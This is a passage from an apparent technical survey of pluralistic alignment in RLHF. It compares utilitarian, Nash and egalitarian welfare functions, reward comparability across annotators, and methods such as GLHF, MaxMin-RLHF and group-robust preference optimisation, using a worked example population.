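Learning a separate reward function for each person is enough if everyone gets their own model, but weighing people's preferences against each other also requires the rewards to be comparable. They may not be, because a reward function fitted to one person's choices approaches β · u plus a constant, where u is the person's utility and β measures how consistently they choose the option with higher utility. Both β and the constant can differ between people.

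The constant matters for some social welfare functions. In the example population, B gives the worse-off group the most utility, at 0.5. If every utility in group m were 0.5 higher, its members would make the same choices, but A would be best for the worse-off group, at 0.6. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are. To use egalitarian or Nash welfare, a developer needs further information that fixes a zero point for each person, even if every comparison is labelled with the annotator who made it.

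Differences in precision can also distort the average. If members of group M chose more than 1.5 times as precisely as members of group m, averaging the fitted rewards would put A above C. Careful annotators would count for more than careless ones, even if the outcome mattered no more to them.

Poddar and colleagues noticed that their reward model scored different users on very different scales, which made it harder to train a policy. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data. This put every user on a scale from 0 to 1 and helped in their robot experiments. But these probabilities largely discard the strength of preferences. Averaged over the example population at β = 10, they are the Borda counts from pooled training. A developer who tracked each annotator and then averaged these scores would therefore get the same ranking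 as one who pooled the data from the start.

### Matching the split without identities

Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira do not use annotators' identities in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). As Brodkey and colleagues describe it, the method learns an ensemble of reward functions instead of one. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that score a response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it, so if 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% of the functions should score A higher. Each annotator needs to compare only one pair, because the method uses only the overall split on each pair.

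In the example population, an ensemble of 15 functions could have nine that rank the responses A, B, C and six that rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 60–40, as it should, and the functions correspond to the two groups. But the splits would be the same if five functions ranked the responses A, B, C and each of the other five possible rankings had two functions. Four of the 15 functions would then put B first, although B is nobody's favourite in the population.

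Matching the splits therefore preserves disagreement that a single reward model would hide, but it doesn't show which preferences are held by the same person. It also doesn't show how strongly people hold those preferences, so it can't avoid the impossibility result.

### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

A chatbot company may already know something about its users from their settings, instructions or earlier conversations. If it could use this information to sort them into groups that don't overlap, it could run NLHF in each group. But people belong to several groups at once, and 20 overlapping groups can create more than a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

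Brodkey and colleagues' groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) algorithm handles such groups with one comparison per user. It keeps a lottery over responses for each group. A user who belongs to three groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries. When that user compares two responses, the algorithm shifts all three lotteries towards the preferred response and adjusts the groups' weights. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round of training.

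With enough data, the members of any listed group will not, on average, prefer a fixed lottery to this policy by more than a small margin. A group's margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons its members make. Adding groups widens the margin only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. However, for a group that makes up 1% of users, reaching the same margin takes about 100 times as many comparisons in the whole dataset as it would if every user belonged to the group.

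If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, distortion within each group then approaches a limit no higher than the bound NLHF achieves for the whole population. The researchers proved that this bound can't be improved if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the example population, a policy given each user's group could give A to group M and C to group m. Average utility would be 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the best single response.

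In the coffee experiment, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF. In a second experiment, an AI model played people of different ages, educations and tastes and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.07 under GLHF and 1.36 under NLHF. GLHF improved only slightly on the untrained policy's 1.12 in the coffee experiment, and when choices were very noisy, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than no training. The algorithm also works with a fixed list of responses, so using it for open-ended text would require some approximation.

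### What personalisation leaves open

GLHF's guarantees cover only the groups that the designer lists. In the coffee experiment, the researchers looked at part of the data and then defined groups by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Someone whose tastes depend on something else is not guaranteed to be served well. Demographic groups may be a poor choice for chatbots, since members of the same group often disagreed in the toxicity ratings discussed earlier. Groups based on people's past choices may predict their preferences better but are harder to explain to the people in them.

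They also raise questions of privacy. In tests by Poddar and colleagues, the vectors z formed clusters that matched the types of user, even though the method needs no demographic information, which the paper presents as an advantage. If a vector predicts which answers about religion or politics a person will like, it probably reveals something about their religion or politics. Linking two answers with a random code reveals less, but it also gives the developer much less to work with.

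Another problem is that an answer can affect people other than the user. Suppose someone asks for help writing a convincing false review of a competitor's restaurant. A perfectly personalised model would write a good one because that would please the user. The restaurant's owner made none of the comparisons from which the model learned this user's tastes. Pooled training at least gives other annotators a chance to object. Brodkey and colleagues measure welfare by what users get from the responses they receive, so harm to others counts only if users mind it.

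Finally, some choices have to be the same for everyone. A developer has little information about a new user, so the chatbot needs a default answer. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If members of group m want cautious answers because they think blunt ones endanger the public, giving them C while group M gets A will not satisfy them. For these choices, the developer still has to decide how much each person's utility should count.

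## Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare compared

A developer who knew everyone's utilities would still need a rule for choosing one response for everyone. Research on RLHF mostly considers three social welfare functions: the average utility (utilitarian), the geometric mean of utilities (Nash) and the utility of the worst-off person (egalitarian). Maximizing each one can lead to a different response, even with the same utilities. Deciding between them is partly an ethical question, but it also depends on what a developer can learn from the data about how one person's utility compares with another's.

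### What each function chooses

Let s_i be the share of people in group i, and u_i(x) the group's utility for response x. Then

Utilitarian welfare = Σ s_i · u_i(x),

Nash welfare = Π u_i(x)^(s_i),

Egalitarian welfare = min u_i(x),

where Σ adds over the groups, Π multiplies over them and min takes the lowest value. All three belong to a family called power means:

W_p(x) = [Σ s_i · u_i(x)^p]^(1/p), for positive utilities.

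Setting p = 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to people who are badly off. For the example population, the results are:

| Welfare function | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (p = 1) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | C |
| p = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.53 | C |
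| Nash (p → 0) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 | B |
| p = −1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.42 | B |
| Egalitarian (p → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |

C wins when p is above about 0.17, and B wins below that. A, the majority's favourite, never wins. Under Nash welfare, B wins only narrowly. Moving from C to B raises group M's utility by two-thirds and halves group m's. Nash welfare weights these proportional changes by group size, and the gain to the 60% in M slightly outweighs the loss to the 40% in m.

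The result can also depend on whether a developer counts people or groups. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives every party equal weight, where a party may be one person or a whole stakeholder group, and describes this as a normative choice. If M and m were two such parties, C would beat B with a Nash welfare of 0.55. Egalitarian welfare ignores group size, so B would still win under it if group m made up 0.4% of the population instead of 40%.

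Egalitarian welfare can also produce ties. Suppose a response D gave group M a utility of 0.5 and group m 0.6. The minimum is 0.5 for both B and D, although D is better for group m and worse for nobody. Leximin, a refinement of egalitarian welfare, compares the worst-off first and, if they tie, the next worst-off, so it chooses D.

### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi proved his aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It derives a utilitarian formula from assumptions that don't involve adding utilities. These assumptions are about lotteries, meaning any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

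The first premise is that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. This gives the utility numbers a definite meaning. For a member of group m, utilities of 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.0 for C mean that getting B for certain is as good as a gamble with a 44% chance of C and a 56% chance of A.

The second premise is that society's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, and the third is that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. In Mongin's (1994) statement of the theorem, these premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. If society also treats people symmetrically, the weights are equal. Aouad and colleagues use the theorem to justify average utility as the target for RLHF.

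An example with two people shows how the premises rule out a preference for equality. Outcome X gives them utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives both 0.5. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 0.5 for each person, the same as Z, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third premise implies that society is indifferent too. The second implies that the value of the toss to society is the average of the values of X and Y, which are equal by symmetry. X is therefore as good as Z, even though X gives all the utility to one person.

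Giving the worst-off extra weight requires rejecting a premise, and two RLHF methods do so in different ways. Zhong and colleagues apply the welfare function to each party's expected utility. Under this method, a policy that answers A 54% of the time and C 46% of the time gives both groups an expected utility of about 0.51, slightly more than B's 0.5. The egalitarian version therefore prefers the mixture to B, even though it ranks B above both A and C. Someone who follows expected utility never prefers a mixture to an option that is better than everything in it, so this method violates the second premise.

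Park and colleagues instead combine people's rewards for each response before taking the expectation. In the egalitarian case, the mixture then scores only 0.19, so the method chooses B. Both groups have a higher expected reward from the mixture than from B, so this choice overrides a unanimous preference and conflicts with the usual stronger form of the third premise.

The difference matters for a chatbot that answers many prompts, even if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Zhong and colleagues' approach allows a group that does badly on one prompt to be compensated on another, but Park and colleagues' approach doesn't. Compensation seems reasonable for matters of style, but less so when a single answer could do serious harm.

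### What the average leaves out

Many people object to utilitarian welfare because it doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two equal groups. One group's utilities for three responses are 1, ½ and 0, and the other's are 0, ½ and 1. Every response has an average utility of ½, so utilitarian welfare ranks the compromise of ½ for each group no higher than a response that gives one group 1 and the other 0.

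*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about what goals to give an advanced AI, replies that intuitions about sharing goods may mislead us about sharing utility. Giving £100 to a poor person usually does more good than giving it to a rich one, but utility already takes this into account. If a unit of utility is worth the same to both people, the usual reason for preferring an equal split no longer applies. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because some people think fairness matters apart from its effect on each person's utility.

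Another objection is that the theorem's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which might not measure how well their lives go. A cautious person and a bold one could benefit equally from the same outcomes but choose different gambles. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection. The economist Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems along similar lines. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorems' relevance by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk already exists, and that it can extend to lotteries in a way that obeys the theorem's conditions. The theorem's formula is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This makes the theorem more relevant to utilitarianism, but a critic of utilitarianism could reject the starting assumption.

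RLHF annotators choose between two definite responses rather than between gambles, so the rewards fitted to their choices aren't guaranteed to match the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. A developer who averages these rewards therefore can't simply rely on the theorem.

### Priority for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would accept if they didn't know their position in society. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, which Mongin describes as his version of Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Harsanyi assumed a person in this situation would have an equal chance of being anyone, and so would want the highest average utility. Rawls thought people had no good basis for such probabilities when so much was at stake, and would protect themselves against the worst position. In the example population, Harsanyi's reasoning leads to C and Rawls's to B.

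Priority for the worst-off is most appealing when the same people would otherwise lose every vote, as group m might under majority rule. Choosing B guarantees them a moderate result. However, Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of society and goods such as liberties and income. A slightly disappointing answer from a chatbot matters much less, and users can often ask for another.

The main difficulty with egalitarian welfare is that the smallest gain to the worst-off outweighs any loss to everyone else. Suppose a response E gave group M a utility of 0.49 and group m 1.0. Its average would be 0.69, but egalitarian welfare would still rank B higher because B's lowest utility is 0.50. Leximin would also rank B higher, since other people's utilities affect its ranking only when the worst-off tie.

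A developer who finds this too extreme can use a power mean with a moderately negative p, which gives strong but not absolute priority to people who are badly off. At p = −1, E scores 0.62 and B 0.50, and B wins only when p falls below about −25. However, someone has to choose p, and it is hard to give a principled reason for −1 over −2.

### Nash welfare and individual scales

Nash welfare appeals to developers who don't trust the scale on which each person's utility is measured. Suppose a labelling error multiplies all of group M's utilities by 10. The average now ranks A first, and the minimum ranks C first because group m appears worse off under every response. Nash welfare still ranks B first, since the error multiplies every response's score by the same factor. Zhong and colleagues point out that no other member of the power-mean family has this property.

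Nash welfare, however, depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If everyone in the example population got 0.2 more utility from every response, C would become the response with the highest Nash welfare, by 0.71 to 0.70. The geometric mean also makes no sense when some utilities are negative. If one person's utility is zero, the response scores zero, however much everyone else likes it.

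Some researchers see this last property as an advantage. *GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant using one welfare score for the user and another for the model. It combines them with a geometric mean, partly because joint welfare then falls to zero if either side is neglected. This choice is easier to defend with two parties than with a million annotators, any one of whom could veto a response.

The usual remedy is to measure each person's utility from a default outcome, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash welfare then multiplies people's gains over the default. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't affect these gains, because it cancels. But someone has to choose the default. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in game-theoretic safety scenarios, uses each player's lowest payoff. In the example population, this gives A and C a score of zero, because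 each is one group's least favourite, so B wins automatically. With many annotators, nearly every response may be somebody's least favourite and so score zero.

The default could also be what people get from the model before preference training. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, group M gets 0.50 on average and group m gets 0.53. No single response improves on this default for both groups. B, the compromise that wins under the first default, is inadmissible here because it leaves group m slightly worse off.

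### What has to be comparable between people

The three functions need different kinds of information about how people's utilities relate to each other:

| Welfare function | What it needs | A change that doesn't matter | A change that can alter the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A unit of utility that is worth the same for everyone | Adding a constant to one person's utilities | Multiplying one person's utilities |
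| Nash | A meaningful zero for each person | Multiplying one person's utilities | Adding a constant to one person's utilities |
| Egalitarian | Levels that show who is worse off | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities | Either of the above changes to one person's utilities |

Preference comparisons don't provide the information needed to calculate utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare, because each person's fitted rewards contain an unknown added constant and an unknown scale factor. A developer has to add assumptions about them.

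Zhong and colleagues assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features plus a constant C₀, which is the same for every party and large enough to keep all the rewards positive. Since C₀ cancels when an annotator compares two responses, no amount of comparison data can reveal the right value, and they acknowledge that different values may lead to different policies. In the example above, adding 0.2 changed the Nash choice from B to C. As the constant grows, proportional differences between people shrink and Nash welfare behaves increasingly like the average. A developer who adds a large constant to avoid negative numbers could therefore end up with a nearly utilitarian model without intending to.

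Park and colleagues use a family of rules in which a shared constant makes no difference. If r_i is person i's reward for a response, the combined reward is

(1/α) · log(average of e^(α · r_i)),

or the plain average when α = 0. As α falls, the result approaches the reward of the worst-off person. The family rests on six axioms. Three are mostly technical: raising someone's reward must not lower the total, exchanging two people's rewards must not change it, and small changes must have small effects. The fourth is that people who are indifferent between two options don't influence the choice between them. The fifth, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. The last is that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards leaves the choice unchanged. Power means have a similar property for multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor, but not for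 adding a constant.

In the example population, this rule chooses C when α is above about −1.5 and B when α is below that. If the rewards come from annotators with β = 10, they are ten times as large as the utilities, and the switch happens at −0.15. The same value of α can therefore amount to a mild or a strong preference for equality, depending on how consistently the annotators chose. Adding a different constant to each person's rewards can also change the rule's choice.

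Park and colleagues propose a second kind of feedback, in which annotators divide 100% between the responses instead of picking one. If these percentages follow the Bradley–Terry formula, averaging the annotators' rewards is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their percentages and rescaling it to total 100%. For example, if one annotator states 90–10 and another 50–50, the combined figure is 75–25, compared with 70–30 for a simple average. The geometric mean gives more influence to extreme opinions, so it is especially important that 90% means the same thing to every annotator. It may also encourage annotators to exaggerate.

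### Why careful annotators seem to care more

Suppose two annotators have the same utilities and prefer X to Y by 0.2. One works carefully, with β = 20, and picks X 98% of the time. The other is in a hurry, with β = 5, and picks X 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that sets β to 1 for everyone estimates a reward difference of 4 for the careful annotator and 1 for the hurried one, so the careful annotator appears to care four times as much.

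Such differences can distort the average, as in the earlier case where more precise choices by group M put A above C. They can also mislead a developer who uses egalitarian welfare. If the developer sets each person's average reward to zero, Y's reward is −2 for the careful annotator and −0.5 for the hurried one, so the careful annotator looks worse off with Y even though both have the same utilities.

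Consistency can sometimes reflect how much a choice matters to people, since they may answer more carefully when they care about it, but comparisons alone can't show when this is the reason.

A common response is to put everyone's rewards on the same scale before combining them. A developer can set each person's worst response to 0 and their best to 1, or give each person's rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both methods remove differences in β, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same factor has no effect on the result. A third method divides each person's utilities by their total. The table shows what happens in the example population:

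| Normalisation | Utilitarian choice | Nash choice | Egalitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | B |
| Worst 0, best 1 | A | B | B |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | A | Undefined | B |
| Total of 1 | C | B | B |

The first two methods change the utilitarian choice from C to A because they treat group m's range of 0.9 and group M's range of 0.4 as equal, which removes the information that favoured C. With only two responses, setting the worst to 0 and the best to 1 turns utilitarian welfare into a majority vote. Dividing by the total keeps C as the choice, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person, which comparisons don't provide.

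Normalised scores also depend on which responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a useless response that gives everyone a utility of 0. With each person's worst response at 0 and best at 1, group M now gets 0.43 from C instead of 0. This changes the winner to C, which beats A by 0.66 to 0.64.

Developers could ask annotators about gambles or about the strength of their preferences. Answers about gambles would help separate a person's utilities from their carelessness, but would show only the relative sizes of that person's utility differences. They can't show whether the gap between one person's best and worst responses matters as much as another person's. Developers could treat these gaps as equal to give everyone a similar say, or let them differ to account for some people having more at stake. This is an ethical choice that developers should probably make openly rather than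 leave to a preprocessing step.

### Whether one objective is harder to learn

Zhong and colleagues found that, in their theoretical guarantees, Nash and egalitarian welfare do not need far more data than the average. A large difference would have given developers a practical reason to avoid them. The analysis assumes that every comparison identifies the party that made it, that each party's reward is linear in d known features, and that all the parties' weights lie in a shared space of r dimensions, with r much smaller than d.

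Their method first estimates all the parties' rewards together and works out a range of plausible rewards for each. It then evaluates each policy under the least favourable rewards within those ranges and chooses the policy that does best. This caution keeps the policy away from responses that look good only because the data say little about them. With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best possible welfare by at most a constant times

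C* · √([r² + d · r² · log(d) / M + log(M/δ)] / n),

where M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give.

The bound has the same formula for all three welfare functions, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons from every party. However, C* can differ because the best policy depends on the welfare function. For instance, egalitarian welfare could be harder to learn if the data contain few compromise responses. An upper bound also doesn't show how large the error usually is. The guarantee assumes that annotators answer honestly and that C₀ puts everyone's rewards on a suitable common scale.

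Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses. The minimum number of comparisons per party ranged from 150 to 3,000. Their Nash method got closer to the best possible welfare as the data grew, while a pooled reward model remained well below it. The Nash policy also achieved higher average and minimum welfare than the pooled one. The researchers chose a population that a single reward model couldn't represent, so the simulation shows how pooling can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

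### A test with human ratings

The three functions choose different responses in theory, but people may not notice the difference in practice. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick et al., 2022) describes a test of this with small groups in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions to choose one. Participants then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

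With utilitarian welfare, the system produced statements that received higher average and minimum ratings within the group than those from the same model without the selection step. In about 41% of the rounds where participants had started on different sides of a question, they all agreed with one of the system's statements.

In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues had the system choose statements by utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare. They expected the statements chosen by each measure to score highest on that measure, but none did so reliably. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, and contrary to expectation, statements chosen for average agreement had higher egalitarian welfare than statements chosen to help the most dissatisfied person.

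This is weak evidence that maximising the average is better for the worst-off. If the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 37%. The researchers treat the experiment as a null result. They suggest that choosing by average agreement already helped the most dissatisfied members, which left little for the other functions to improve.

Prediction errors may also have played a part. When a system averages predictions for five people, their errors partly cancel, and if the errors are independent, the average has less than half the typical error of a single prediction. The minimum depends mainly on one person's prediction, so a statement may win because the system overestimated how much its strongest opponent would like it. Bakker and colleagues also assumed that predicted scores were comparable between people, but they had trained the reward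 model on pairwise preferences, which don't establish a common scale.

Later work also suggests that the three functions often favour the same outcome. In *GT-HarmBench*, they do so in 90% of scenarios across six types of game. All the exceptions are versions of Chicken, where two players each want the other to give way. In these, utilitarian welfare is often the same for mutual cooperation as for an outcome in which one player concedes, while Nash and egalitarian welfare favour cooperation. These are two-player games with generated payoffs, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often the functions would agree on annotators' preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the work connecting explicit aggregation rules to RLHF is still in preprints and not settled practice.

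The functions can disagree even in a simple conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can agree on an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, or on one worth 2 to each. The first outcome has the higher average payoff, and the second has the higher minimum. Nash welfare is highest for a coin toss between them, because the product of the expected payoffs is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

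Bakker and colleagues' system chose among statements that a model had written to win broad agreement, so most of them were probably compromises like B. The choice of welfare function matters more when the candidates include responses like A and C, which serve one group at another's expense. Before choosing a function, developers can check how much it matters by scoring the same candidates under all three and looking at the prompts where the selected responses differ.

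## Protecting the worst-off group: methods and results

To maximise the utility of the worst-off group, a developer first has to find out which groups exist and how well the model serves each one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this aim into a training procedure, and later work on badly served groups often starts from it.

### One reward model for each group

The first stage clusters annotators by their choices, like the clustering methods described earlier. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts with a rough reward model for each cluster and alternates between reassigning annotators and refitting the reward models until the assignments stop changing.

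Suppose every member of the example population compares A with C three times at β = 10. At the start, the first reward model predicts that A wins 60% of the time, and the second predicts 40%. The probability of picking A all three times is 22% under the first model and 6% under the second, so an annotator who does this joins the first cluster. An annotator who picks C all three times joins the second. After refitting, the first model predicts that A wins about 98% of the time, and the second predicts that A almost never wins. These match the true rates for groups M and m. Real annotators rarely separate so clearly, and the result can depend on the starting guesses and the number of clusters.

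In the second stage, the developer trains one policy π to maximise

min over clusters k of E[r_k(q, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_k is the reward model of cluster k. Training moves the policy towards the preferences of the cluster with the lowest average reward until another cluster falls behind. If the policy mostly answers A, group m is worst off. If it mostly answers C, group M is worst off, even though it is the majority. With true utilities and no KL penalty, the policy settles at the earlier mixture of 54% A and 46% C, which gives both groups about 0.515.

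Results under egalitarian welfare always depend on where the developer sets zero on each group's scale. If each group's least favourite response scores zero, A's share rises to 69%.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the separate reward models with an impossibility result, under which a single reward cannot align a model with groups whose preferences differ. In the example population at β = 10, pooled training predicts that A wins 59% of its comparisons with C, which is 39 percentage points too low for group M and 59 too high for group m. The pooled model represents smaller groups worse. If group m made up only 10% of the population, the prediction would be 88%, which is 10 points too low for group M and 88 too high for group m.

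However, one combined reward can still be enough to train the policy. *MPO* (2025), a paper on mixing models trained for different preferences, links the max-min objective to training on a weighted sum of rewards. The lowest of several rewards is also the smallest weighted average they can have, so maximising the minimum means maximising the weighted average under the least favourable weights. In the example population, these are 69% for group M and 31% for group m. With a KL penalty, training on a single reward with the least favourable weights gives the same policy as the max-min objective. Pooled comparisons can't supply this reward, because they don't show the groups' separate preferences or which weights to use.

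Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with preferences about sentiment and conciseness, and on Tulu2-7B. They report that it works well when preferences are diverse. One drawback is that each cluster's reward model is trained only on that cluster's comparisons. The model for a small cluster therefore has little data, even for learning qualities such as accuracy that annotators in all the clusters want.

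### Giving more weight to groups with a high loss

Sometimes the developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use this information to protect groups without training a reward model. They add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently, and they build on the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO averages the loss over all comparisons, which gives a group with 2% of the data about 2% of the influence. Their method raises the weights of groups with a high loss and scales each group's effect on training accordingly. (The paper's abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.)

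A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts its members' choices, which can differ a lot from how badly the model serves them. When people care less about a choice, their choices are harder to predict and their loss is higher. Suppose a model predicts the exact probabilities of both groups' choices between A and B at β = 10. Its average loss is still 0.37 for group M and 0.09 for group m, because members of group M pick their favourite only 88% of the time, compared with 98% for group m. Training cannot remove this difference, but a method that uses only loss would still shift weight towards group M, which has half as much at stake in this choice.

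A group can also have a low loss even though the model serves it badly. This can happen when every response available to the group is poor but one is clearly the worst, because the model can then easily learn to predict the members' choices.

On the other hand, loss has the same units for every group, so the developer doesn't need a common utility scale or zero point. Reweighting by loss also stops a large group's data from crowding out a small group's. A developer could make loss a better guide by subtracting the lowest loss achievable for each group, but estimating that minimum would require repeated judgments of the same pairs.

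### Tests of averaging, the minimum and adaptive weights

Concentrating on one group may lower the average or waste information from the others. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treated each country as a group. In one task, the model estimated what share of people would choose each answer, and in the other, it ranked the answers by popularity.

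The training was federated, so each group kept its own data. A small predictor for each country scored the model's output, and a central server received only the scores. The server then took the average, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive combination of the scores.

The adaptive rule keeps a running record h of each group's scores and gives lower-scoring groups more weight, in proportion to e^((1 − h)/0.1). With two groups whose records are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 27% and 73%. When all the groups have similar scores, the rule switches to a plain average.

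The choice of rule made little difference when the model estimated shares. In runs that rewarded a small distance between the model's estimates and each country's predicted answers, the distance for the worst-served country was 0.06 under averaging, the minimum and the adaptive rule. In runs that rewarded putting answers in the right positions, the adaptive rule had a higher average score than averaging (0.61 vs. 0.58) but a slightly lower score for the worst-served country (0.45 vs. 0.47). The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its results table lists that figure as the average. These runs therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that adaptive weights help the worst-served groups.

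The follow-up study has stronger results. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested a revised adaptive rule on three small models and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. They report gains of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group. The largest gain came from the ranking task on the international survey, where the worst-served country's scores were:

| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
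|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

The 28% figure is for Gemma, where the worst-served country scored 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on the most common answers, which lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.434 to 0.329. Compared with the original model, APPA's gain was only 6%. In most of the other runs, APPA gained between 2% and 21% over averaging. On the ranking task with US groups, the minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst-served group on two of the three models.

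The minimum rule often loses on the measure it is named after, possibly because the server takes the lowest score separately for each question, while the worst-served country is the one with the lowest average over all questions. Helping a different country on each question may do little for the country that is furthest behind overall. APPA's running record is closer to what the researchers measure, and part of its advantage may come from that similarity rather than from giving every group some influence.

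The scores also measure only how well one set of answers matches each country's predicted survey responses, and nobody in those countries rated the model. The researchers' fairness index reaches its maximum whenever all groups have equal scores, including when those scores are low. In some of the 2025 runs it was 1.00 even though the model ranked the answers exactly right for fewer than a third of the questions.

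Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that pooling the data is itself what harms minorities. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group preferred concise responses, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. The researchers then compared a pooled reward model with separate models for three clusters, using raters they had left out of the training data:

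| Group, as labelled in the paper | Accuracy of pooled model | Accuracy of separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the groups were the same size, with 20 raters each, so the experiment can't show that pooling favours larger groups. The pooled model also did worse than guessing, which suggests it was a poor baseline for reasons other than disagreement. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

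Separate models clearly helped in this simulation, but the researchers evaluated each group using its own cluster's model and did not train a language model. Combining the groups' rewards into one policy is harder.

### A minimum level for each person

Max-min training keeps prioritising the worst-off group even when that group is already doing well. Developers could instead set a minimum acceptable level for everyone and maximise the average subject to that minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this harm-bounded alignment.

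The method summarises a model by its impact vector ψ, which measures how far the model's choices shift outcomes towards each feature of a response, compared with tossing a coin. For each choice between two responses, the method takes the difference between their features (first minus second) and multiplies it by p − ½, where p is the probability that the model picks the first response. The impact vector is the average of these products over all the choices the model faces in use. For example, suppose the model faces only one choice, and it always picks the first response, which is 2 units longer and 1 unit less cautious than the second. Then ψ is (1, −0.5). Person n's welfare is θ_n · ψ, where θ_n lists how much that person values each feature. Someone who values length at 0.1 and caution at 0.4 has a welfare of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so they would be better off with a coin toss.

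Let U_n be person n's welfare, w_n their weight in the average and b_n their floor. The developer then solves

maximise Σ w_n · U_n, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every person n.

Welfare is linear in ψ, and the possible impact vectors form a convex set, so this is a standard linear optimisation problem. If the floor is zero, a solution always exists, because a model that chooses at random gives everyone exactly zero.

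The solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum,

Σ (w_n + η_n) · U_n,

where η_n is extra weight for person n. To see why, attach a price η_n to each floor and add η_n · (U_n − b_n) to the objective. The floors b_n are constants, so removing them does not affect which model is best, and what remains is the weighted sum. The price is zero for anyone who is above their floor. Only people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

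The same method works with the utilities of the example population. The table shows the best policy as the developer raises the floor for both groups:

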